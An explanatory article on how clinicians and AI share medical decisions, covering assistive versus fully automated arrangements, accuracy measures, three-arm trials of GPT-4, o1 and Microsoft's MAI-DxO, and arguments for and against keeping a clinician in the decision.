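# Clinicians and AI in medical decisions: working together, full automation, and joint training with computer scientists

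## The choice between assistance and automation

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that takes patient data, such as an image, a blood result or a written history, and produces a finding, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Hospitals and screening programmes use it to read X-rays, look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries. When such software can make a decision, a health service can leave that decision to a clinician, give it to the software, or combine the two. The medical profession has mostly favoured combining them, with the software assisting the clinician.

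### One X-ray, five arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, when a patient with a cough has a chest X-ray, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) studies the image and writes a report. The doctor who ordered the X-ray then acts on the report.

A hospital can use clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. For example, the software can mark suspicious areas on an image, and the radiologist weighs the marks before writing the report. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a product of this kind from DeepHealth, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

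Alternatively, the software drafts the report, and the radiologist reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. No report goes out unsigned. Aidoc (2026), a company that sells clinical AI, describes its First Read product this way. The FDA has given First Read a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not clear the product for sale.

A hospital willing to take more risk might send the software's report straight to the patient's doctor and have a radiologist check a sample of the reports a month later. If this audit showed that the software misses small tumours, the hospital could change or withdraw it, but patients whose tumours had been missed would find out late or never.

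Finally, the software can work without a radiologist. The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts this for tuberculosis (TB). In people aged 15 and over, programmes may use software "in place of human readers" to interpret chest X-rays for screening and triage. WHO made this recommendation in 2021 and kept it in a later guideline (WHO, 2025). The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes the result in Tanzania, where a patient may receive a TB classification that no radiologist or clinical officer has reviewed before the next step in care.

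These arrangements differ in what must happen before a decision takes effect. With a human in the loop, a person must first make or approve each decision, whether the radiologist works unaided, consults the software's marks or signs its drafts. Under full automation, the AI's decision takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. Software is therefore still fully automated if its reports are audited only after they go out.

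Override buttons make it harder to tell assistance from automation. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three levels of autonomy in the scheme that the American Medical Association adopted for billing. At the lowest level, the device offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician must act to carry it out. At the middle level, the device starts the plan and alerts the physician, who can stop it. At the highest, the device acts, and the physician has to take the initiative to intervene. If a plan goes ahead unless a physician objects, it can proceed without anyone reviewing the case, so the arrangement is full automation even if the physician can override it. The lowest level, by contrast, keeps a human in the loop, although it is classed as autonomous.

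Other scales define levels of autonomy differently. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that run a whole workflow with minimal oversight and call a human for exceptions. One of the six levels in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) is "AI working alongside humans", which does not specify who must approve what. Such loose definitions affect the statistics. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 8,532 registered studies of health AI. It counted 184 trials of semi-autonomous systems on its autonomy scale but only 6 by a separate label for stage of development, and attributed the difference to inconsistent labelling in the source data.

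A system designed to assist clinicians can also end up automating decisions in practice. Brown and Yamoah note that staff may act on a system's outputs without review because of workload or poor infrastructure. A radiologist who signs drafts without reading them provides only nominal oversight.

### Several arrangements in one hospital

A hospital can choose between assistance and automation separately for each decision, so it can use both. American billing codes class a service as assistive if the software detects something for the physician to analyse, augmentative if it also measures or analyses, and autonomous if it interprets the data and draws the clinical conclusion. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists an assistive code for assessing cardiac risk from an electrocardiogram, an augmentative one for coronary blood flow, an autonomous one for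 insulin recommendations, and a code for automated retinal diagnosis.

Hospitals could also automate some readings of a single kind of examination and leave others to clinicians, depending on what the software finds. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reported that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in spring 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed. According to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, he planned to bring in a radiologist for breast screening only when the software flags an image as abnormal. That would be full automation for the women it clears and human review for the rest. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, answered that any AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and death. Neither statement came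 with data, and settling the dispute would require knowing how often the software clears an image that it should have flagged.

### What is wrong, and what to do next

Diagnosis means working out what is wrong with the patient, while management means choosing what to do about it, such as ordering another test, starting a drug, operating, waiting or sending the patient home. Software that does well at one may be of little use for the other. Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging*, argue that a prediction with no link to a specific choice, such as changing a treatment or the date of a follow-up scan, stays abstract and hard to use. Their example is prostate cancer, where changes in a patient's haemoglobin during therapy affect what the doctor should plan next. A tool that takes in only images has no access to these haemoglobin readings.

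In the TB screening sequence that Scott (2025) describes, the software gives each X-ray an abnormality score, the programme compares the score with a threshold, and people above the threshold should have a laboratory test for the bacterium. The software alone thus determines who gets the test, but the laboratory result, not the X-ray score, confirms the disease. A false alarm therefore does less harm than a miss, which sends the person home untreated and possibly infectious to others. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the evidence review behind the recommendation, lists as a drawback that the software cannot detect lung disease other than TB, so clinicians still need to look for the cause of a cough when the score is low.

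Image reading is in some ways an easy case for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) points out that AI's successes with retinal, skin and pathology images involve self-contained tasks, where the software can often ignore the wider context. The paper contrasts these tasks with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the direction of change matters more than the patient's state at any one moment. Two patients may have identical readings at noon when one is nearly ready for discharge and the other will soon need intensive care. A model given only those readings would make the same prediction for both. Good results on medical images are therefore weak evidence about how AI would perform in conditions like sepsis.

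### Measures of accuracy

Four measures recur in the research. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Positive predictive value is the share of people testing positive who have the condition, and negative predictive value is the share of people testing negative who do not have it.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, give real figures for all four measures. They ran a commercial product on 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five British hospital sites in a silent trial, in which the software ran in the background without influencing care. Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97% and its specificity was 35%. It flagged nearly all the abnormal X-rays, but also about two-thirds of the normal ones. The radiologists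 agreed with the software on 57% of the X-rays it flagged and 94% of those it cleared.

The remaining 6% of cleared X-rays comes to roughly 750 images, but most were not dangerous errors. After setting aside 412 cases in which language software had mislabelled the radiologist's report, experts found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues report this as 0.05% of all X-rays. For a hospital that wanted to leave the cleared images unread, the relevant rate would be 31 out of the 12,422 that the software cleared, or about one in 400.

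Lowering the threshold for a positive result increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so more disease is caught and there are more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Brown and Yamoah cite an early validation of one TB product in Tanzania that found a value of 0.84.

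Predictive values depend also on prevalence, that is, on how common the condition is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

WHO compared TB software products at a threshold that gave 90% sensitivity. If specificity at that threshold were 70%, then among 1,000 people in a community where 2% have TB, the software would flag 18 of the 20 who have it and 294 who do not, so about 6% of the people flagged would have TB. Among 1,000 clinic patients of whom 15% have TB, the same software would flag 135 with the disease and 255 without, so about 35% of those flagged would have it. Prevalence is typically below 5% in screening and between 10% and 20% among people who come to a clinic, which is one reason WHO assessed the two uses separately.

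Much research on diagnosis uses vignettes, written patient cases that test diagnostic or treatment reasoning, instead of real patients. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, wrote nine vignettes, collected analyses of them from physicians and AI models, and had 37 physicians score the analyses. Vignettes let researchers give the same case to every physician and model without putting anyone at risk. Their weakness is that someone has already chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is much of the work in a clinic.

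### Image classifiers and language models

The two kinds of AI in this research fail differently. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to score a fixed set of findings, so it can score a finding wrongly but cannot report one outside that set. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4o, is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language; versions that also accept images can draft an entire X-ray report. An LLM has a far wider range than a classifier, but it can state things that were never in its input, an error known as hallucination. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America on a debate in late 2025, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong estimated that 15–20% of AI-generated reports contained hallucinations or unsupported statements. Among four models that she compared, the rate ranged from 5% to 55%. She expected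 the problem to be solved very soon, and figures of that age are a poor guide to current models. In a Stanford preprint, which Futurism summarised in 2026, models did well on chest X-ray benchmarks without receiving the X-rays, and explained findings in images that did not exist. The two kinds of AI also need different tests. Applying a threshold to a classifier's score gives a yes or a no, so sensitivity can be calculated by counting, but for a free-text report someone must first decide which statements count as errors.

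### How assistance became the default

In 2009 the informatics researcher Charles Friedman proposed what he called the fundamental theorem of his field, which holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) recount in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* that he meant to turn attention from automation towards strengthening human thought. Because no AI system could guarantee freedom from error, researchers mostly studied AI as an aid to a physician who makes the decision, as Xu and colleagues observe.

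Radiologists came to expect a stronger result, called complementarity, in which the clinician and AI together outperform either alone. The argument for it is reasonable. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) explains that people tend to err because of fatigue, distraction or failures of perception, and software because of unfamiliar data or missing context. Since their errors overlap only in part, each could catch some of the other's. Whether this happens depends on the clinician knowing when to defer to the software and when to overrule it.

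In experiments, human-AI pairs have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments from many fields and found a difference of −0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores. Pairs gained where the human was the stronger party and lost where the AI was. That work mostly covered older kinds of AI. For generative AI, which includes LLMs, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers and also found that pairs fell short of the better party, by 0.35, though they beat humans alone by 0.53.

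Friedman's theorem still holds, because it compares the assisted person only with the same person unassisted. The stronger expectation does not hold as a general rule, though it can't be ruled out for any particular clinical task. The evidence for the shortfall comes from 171 of 1,955 comparisons, drawn from all fields, and results varied enormously between experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks. Pairs also did better when the human and AI divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory. Evidence from medicine also gives reason to doubt the stronger expectation. For example, Rahmim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which help from an LLM did not improve physicians' scores, and an LLM alone outscored them.

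Payne and colleagues have since restated the theorem for whole health systems. They claim that a system that "continuously optimizes human-AI collaboration" will outperform humans or AI alone, but they offer this as a viewpoint and report no new data. A system could also meet that description by handing some tasks entirely to AI, so the claim does not settle the choice between assistance and automation. Radiologists still lean towards assistance. RSNA reported that 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll at the 2025 debate thought AI was not good enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely on its own.

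### What a health service has to settle

Asking whether an AI system is intelligent enough to be trusted gets a hospital nowhere much. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests more useful questions, among them what evidence would suffice for the next level of action and which errors are disproportionately dangerous. For a health service with a particular decision in view, the questions come in an order, because the answer to each narrows the next:

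1. What exactly is the decision, a diagnosis or a step in management, and which mistake would do the most harm?
2. On the same cases, who does best: the clinician, the AI, or the two together?
3. If the AI does as well alone, what other reasons are there to keep a clinician in the decision?
4. Which cases should go to the AI, which to the clinician, and which to both?
5. Where both judge a case, when and in what form should the clinician see the AI's opinion?
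6. Do real patients fare better under the new arrangement than under the old one?
7. What evidence would justify letting the AI's decisions take effect unreviewed, and who would notice if its performance declined?
8. Who on the staff knows enough medicine and enough computer science to answer the other seven?

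## Comparing the clinician, the AI and the two together on test cases

To find out who does best on a decision, researchers can give the same cases to clinicians working as usual, to clinicians who may consult the AI, and to the AI alone. Many studies include only two of these groups, or arms, and adding the third could change the conclusion.

A study of clinicians with and without AI shows whether the AI helps them, but the AI alone might have done far better than either group. Comparing the AI with unaided clinicians shows which is more accurate, but not how clinicians perform when they receive the AI's advice. If a hospital then buys the software as an aid, it is using the software in a way the study didn't test. Comparing assisted clinicians only with the AI leaves out how well clinicians do unaided, so it can't show whether the hospital needed the software.

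Two trials of GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, show what an AI-alone arm adds. Without that arm, one trial would look like a failure for the AI and the other like a success for AI assistance.

### GPT-4 and diagnosis

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians, 26 fully trained attendings and 24 residents still in training, to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references, such as Google and UpToDate. They had an hour for up to six vignettes, each giving a real patient's history, examination findings and test results. The physicians could not question or examine the patient. GPT-4 also worked alone from the same text.

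For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer gave points for each part. A score of 76% therefore means 76% of the available points, not 76% of patients correctly diagnosed.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without it, with an interval from 2 to 30. Physicians with GPT-4 finished each case slightly faster than those without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

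GPT-4 had a good deal to offer on these cases, but the physicians did not get that benefit, so a hospital that compared only the two physician groups might have concluded that it had nothing to offer. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the physicians may have written poor prompts, clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but Goh and colleagues tested none of these explanations. The review also points out that the interval rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one, so the trial does not prove that access makes no difference.

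The AI-alone arm was also not fully comparable with the other two. The researchers refined a prompt for GPT-4 and pasted in each case with its questions, while the physicians wrote their own prompts without training. The gap between 92% and 76% therefore reflects both how well the physicians prompted GPT-4 and how well they judged its answers. Everett and colleagues addressed this problem in *From Tool to Teammate* with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The 92% also came from only three runs through six cases. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to support AI diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts.

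### GPT-4 and management

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), much the same team, then tested how physicians manage patients. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, they gave 92 physicians up to five vignettes, and half of the physicians could again use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The physicians received the information in stages and could not change earlier answers.

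Management is harder to score than diagnosis because several plans may be reasonable. If a scan of a hospital patient happens to show a 2 cm lung nodule, an immediate biopsy may suit someone who is unlikely to return, while repeat scans may suit someone with a short life expectancy. Expert panels therefore wrote a rubric for each case that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. The rubric for a 72-year-old who developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery gave up to 23 points for the initial tests, the decision on blood thinners and later monitoring. Few physicians would mention everything on a rubric like this, so a score near 40% is not a failing mark.

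Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, against 35.7% for those without it. After adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, the estimated gain was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, so the physicians who used it added nothing measurable to its score, though the interval was wide enough for them to have raised it by 7 points or lowered it by 9. Without the GPT-4-only arm, the study would have shown a clear benefit from assistance, but not whether physicians improved on GPT-4.

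In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggested that doctors with such scores may be unconsciously deferring to the AI. That is possible, but equal averages are weak evidence for it, because the physicians could have corrected some of GPT-4's mistakes and made as many of their own. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing GPT-4's advice with each physician's final answer.

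Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than the others, who averaged eleven and a half minutes. Adjusting for this extra time reduced the gain only to 5.4 points, but adjusting for the length of the answers reduced it to 3.7. Longer answers tended to score higher, and the rubric had no penalty for wrong answers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing more thorough answers rather than making better decisions.

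Because the rubric did not account for wrong answers, one reviewer, who did not know which group had written each response, separately rated them all for possible harm. He rated harm as highly likely for 4.2% of the responses written with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those written without it, and as having a medium likelihood for 8.5% and 11.4% respectively. The share that could cause severe harm or death was almost identical, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without. These ratings do not suggest a large increase in risk, but they are one person's judgement, which the team presented as exploratory, and a hospital could not use them to show that assistance is safe.

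### A newer model on the same cases

GPT-4's management score soon looked low. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a paper in *Science*, gave both sets of vignettes to o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. They compared its answers with the scores from the earlier trials. The median scores were:

| Cases | Physicians with usual references | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
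|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Management, five vignettes | 34% | 41% | 42% | 89% |

On management, o1-preview outscored physicians using GPT-4 by about 42 points (confidence interval 32 to 52), a lead unlikely to be due to chance. On diagnosis, even its 20-point lead over physicians using ordinary references fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-4's diagnostic scores were already high, which left little room for improvement, and o1-preview answered each of the six cases only once.

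No physician in the table worked with o1-preview. With it, their management scores might have risen from 41% to nearly 89%, or they might have ignored much of its advice, as the physicians in the diagnosis trial may have done with GPT-4. In the management trial, physicians using GPT-4 tied with GPT-4 alone, but that result can't be carried over to o1-preview, which scores twice as high. The size of o1-preview's gain over GPT-4 is also somewhat uncertain, because different physicians graded its answers and the rubric still rewarded completeness without penalising mistakes.

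### Emergency patients in Boston

In a vignette, someone has already picked out the useful facts, so Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They compared two attending specialists in internal medicine with GPT-4o and o1, the full release of the model they had used on the vignettes.

The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compares models with two physicians at three moments: triage, when a nurse decides how soon a doctor should see the patient; the emergency physician's evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. The models and physicians read the same text. At triage, this gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. Later, they received the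 treating doctors' notes, laboratory results and written reports of scans. Each produced a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of what the illness might be, limited to five entries. The physicians could not see the patient, ask questions or order tests.

Two other attendings read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the true diagnosis. They then scored the lists from 0 to 5, and Brodeur and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as a success, meaning the list contained the diagnosis or something very close to it. Software had put all the lists into one format to hide their source. This worked well, as one grader answered "can't tell" about the source of 84% of the lists and the other about 94%.

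At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. After the emergency physician's evaluation, the figures were 55, 47 and 40, and at admission they were 62, 60 and 53. o1's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients to two as the record grew, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

The result at triage is impressive because the model had little information and the cases were real, but it does not show that AI beats emergency doctors in general. Every patient in the sample was later admitted, so the test could not show how o1 would handle the many people whom emergency departments examine and send home. By the time of admission, the notes also contained the treating doctors' assessment, which gave o1 and the two physicians a diagnosis to agree or disagree with. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge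 that emergency decisions often depend more on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately than on naming the disease. Xing, quoted by Science Media Centre, also objects that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. The average would not show whether the errors fell mostly on older people or on those who speak little English.

Another of their experiments measured how many of the conditions that a doctor must not miss appeared in the first list of possible diagnoses, using 18 teaching cases. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly better than for GPT-4, attendings or residents. A model can evidently be more accurate overall without being proven better at catching dangerous conditions.

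The emergency comparison did not test physicians and o1 working together. The two physicians gave their opinions without seeing o1's, and the doctors treating the patients saw neither set of opinions. The results therefore support testing o1 as a second opinion, but they do not measure how much doctors would gain from it.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In both GPT-4 trials and in the emergency test, someone else had decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint from Microsoft, includes these decisions in its comparison. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI starts with a short summary and has to request everything else from a "gatekeeper", a language model that reveals a finding only when asked for it. Each is scored on both the accuracy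 of the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) makes a language model play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test. Microsoft claimed in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that the system diagnosed up to 85% of the cases correctly, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, reported 85.5% for the system and 20% for 21 physicians, and objected that bold claims rested on research that had not been peer reviewed.

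*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, after peer review. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* that MAI-DxO scored about 83% on the journal cases. Generalist physicians scored about 22% without references and 36% when they could use textbooks and online resources. On separate cases from an emergency department database, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

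The size of MAI-DxO's reported advantage depends on what the physicians were allowed to use. The system was 3.7 times as accurate as physicians with no references and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who could look things up. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) bases its "more than twice" on the second figure. That comparison is fairer because any doctor can look things up, but it still leaves out help from colleagues. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) relays a criticism from TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would pass cases this hard to specialists or a team. The study therefore supports the claim that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone on rare and puzzling illnesses, but it does not show that the system beats the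 specialists or teams who would normally handle them.

In some configurations, MAI-DxO also maintained about 81% accuracy while ordering tests at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. Those savings are simulated, since no one ran or paid for the tests. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) stresses that the research used simulations rather than consultations with patients, though Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The published accuracy figures compare the system with physicians working without it, so they don't show how accurate physicians would be if they could consult MAI-DxO.

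### The better of the two as the benchmark

The two GPT-4 trials suggest a general way to read a three-arm study. Call the unaided clinician's average score H, the AI's score A and the score of the two together C. Two subtractions then answer two different questions:

benefit to the clinician = C − H

complementarity = C − (the larger of H and A)

In the diagnosis trial, the benefit was 76 − 74, or 2 points, and complementarity was 76 − 92, or −16 points. In the management trial, the benefit was 7.3 points and complementarity was −0.7 points, based on raw averages. AI assistance can therefore improve clinicians' scores but still leave them below the AI's score alone.

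In their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone applied the stricter benchmark, comparing the human and AI together with whichever of the two scored better alone. This requires scores for the human, the AI and the pair. Pairs did better than this benchmark when the human was stronger than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger.

A made-up example shows how a clinician using an AI can do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and the clinician on 75, including 5 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. She is then wrong on 20 of the cases that the AI gets right. Her decision to keep her own view or accept the AI's answer matters in those 25 cases. She should overrule the AI in 5 of them and accept its answer in the other 20. If she keeps her own view half the time in both groups, she corrects 2.5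 of the AI's errors but overrules 10 of its correct answers, so the pair gets 82.5 cases right. To beat the AI, she would have to keep her own view in these cases more than four times as often when she is right as when she is wrong.

If the scores are reversed, so that the clinician is right on 90 cases and the AI on 75, she would need to be just as discerning to improve on 90. But if she cannot tell who is right, she can keep her own answers and still get 90. When the AI is the stronger of the two, a clinician who keeps her own answers gets 75, which is 15 fewer than the AI alone.

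A hospital therefore has a reason to test the AI alone before deciding how to use it. When clinicians are clearly better at a task, offering them the AI's opinion is a reasonable bet. When the AI is clearly better, the hospital needs evidence from that particular task before assuming that a clinician's review will improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages can guide expectations about a medical LLM but can't replace that evidence.

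Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two meta-analyses from 2026, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues. On several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with an LLM did better on average than clinicians without one. The effect varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and there was a substantial risk that studies were biased or that disappointing ones had gone unpublished. These averages make Goh and colleagues' null result on diagnosis look less typical, but they concern only the benefit to the clinician, not complementarity.

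Lam and colleagues, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that physician input improved the models. This is a reason not to assume that the 16-point loss in the diagnosis trial is typical when a doctor is involved. The physician's effect seems to depend on the task, the model and how the physician and model work together.

### Judging a new study

Someone deciding whether the next such study applies to their own hospital can start with six questions.

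1. Who chose the cases, and from what? Goh and colleagues picked their six diagnostic vignettes from a set of 105 and avoided both simple cases and exceedingly rare ones. The journal cases in Microsoft's test are famous for their difficulty. Neither set shows how often an AI would order needless tests for people with a minor illness. A random sample of patients from the clinic that will use the AI is better evidence.

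2. How much work had someone done before the AI saw the case? A tidy summary removes the need to take a history, notice what is missing and discard what is irrelevant. Bokov and colleagues cite a test by Hager and colleagues on 2,400 real cases, which also covered gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and following treatment guidelines. Strong diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee adequate performance on the rest.

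3. What earns a point, and what loses one? On one set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview a perfect score for 78 of 80 answers, against 28 of 80 for attendings, but the scale measured how well the answers documented clinical reasoning. A busy doctor may reason well and write little. It also matters whether the graders knew who wrote the answers and whether they agreed with each other. In the emergency test, the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

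4. What could the clinicians use? They should have the references, time and colleagues that they have at work, and they should be the clinicians who normally handle such cases. If the researchers withheld the patient, the study compares readers of a record.

5. Could the AI have met the cases in training? Published cases carry this risk. Brodeur and colleagues checked it on 143 journal cases: o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published after. The difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out some help from memory. The diagnostic vignettes in the GPT-4 trial are safer, because nobody has ever released them publicly.

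6. Which model did the researchers test, and when? Bokov and colleagues ran eight AI set-ups on 190 difficult cases and found that the choice of model affected quality more than the format of the answer did. GPT-5.6 Sol, released well after GPT-4 and o1, led on every measure, although another language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, did the scoring. An old score for the AI alone probably understates what current models can do. An old score for physicians with AI is harder to update, because a better model may change how often they follow its advice, so a hospital considering a new model needs fresh results for both.

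## Reasons for keeping a clinician in the decision, and how far each holds

Even if a hospital finds from those fresh results that the AI alone does at least as well as its clinicians do with AI help, professional bodies would still want a clinician to make the decision. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies in June 2026 to keep AI from replacing physicians' judgement. The American College of Physicians also wants AI to have only a supporting role.

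*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, takes the opposite side. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that AI alone will soon outdo physicians, whether or not they use AI, at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Their argument still needs an answer, which depends on why one wants a clinician involved.

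### The clinician as a check on the AI

A clinician who reads the AI's output before it takes effect can stop a mistake from reaching the patient. She could do this even if she makes more mistakes than the AI overall, as long as she makes different ones.

A study at a Boston primary care clinic gives some idea of how often a reviewer finds something to correct. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, asked 100 adults to describe their symptoms to Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE is an LLM system that takes a history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. Physicians watched every chat live and could stop it to protect the patient, but never had to. In three cases the physician added a remark: once to rule out an emergency, once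 to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had treated a past operation as a future one. The physicians therefore found little to correct, but the clinic had already screened out patients with emergencies, known pregnancies or mental health complaints.

Reviewers may have more errors to catch in harder cases. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes tests of 21 language models, which still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. The hospital group sees this as a reason to keep a human in the loop. The tests show that the models make mistakes, but a hospital would also need evidence that its clinicians would notice them, and reviewers often miss AI errors.

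Emanuel and colleagues go further and argue that the reviewer is likely to make things worse. They rely partly on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI that was better than they were did worse than the AI alone. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One explanation they offer is that people tend to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

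Whether a reviewer helps comes down to three rates. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

net gain per case = (e × c) − [(1 − e) × w]

Suppose the AI errs in 10% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In every 100 cases, she corrects 5 errors and introduces 1.8. If the hospital buys a better model that errs in 2% of cases, and she reviews its answers just as well as before, she corrects 1 error in every 100 cases and introduces about 2. Her review now adds about one error per 100 cases overall.

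Clinicians who rely on AI might also become less skilled at working without it. Emanuel and colleagues expect this deskilling, which researchers have already documented among doctors who used AI during colonoscopy. A deskilled reviewer would correct fewer of the AI's errors.

The formula gives every error equal weight, but a hospital should weigh errors by the harm they do. If the errors the clinician corrects are missed heart attacks and those she introduces are unnecessary blood tests, her review is still worth having. A hospital can find out which errors its clinicians correct and introduce only by recording what they change and what happens to the patients afterwards.

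Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine with chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. The comparison is imperfect because a chess computer has the full position, while medical software often has only part of the information that a clinician could gather.

### What the clinician can find out

A clinician can press on a painful abdomen, notice that a patient is hiding something, or remember that the local pharmacy has run out of a drug. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a dermatology study in which clinicians clearly outperformed a leading AI by using the patient's history and other cues the AI did not have. The paper objects to research that treats clinicians as simple verifiers of the AI's output. On this view, clinicians mainly contribute new information, and asking them to recheck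 the same image wastes that contribution.

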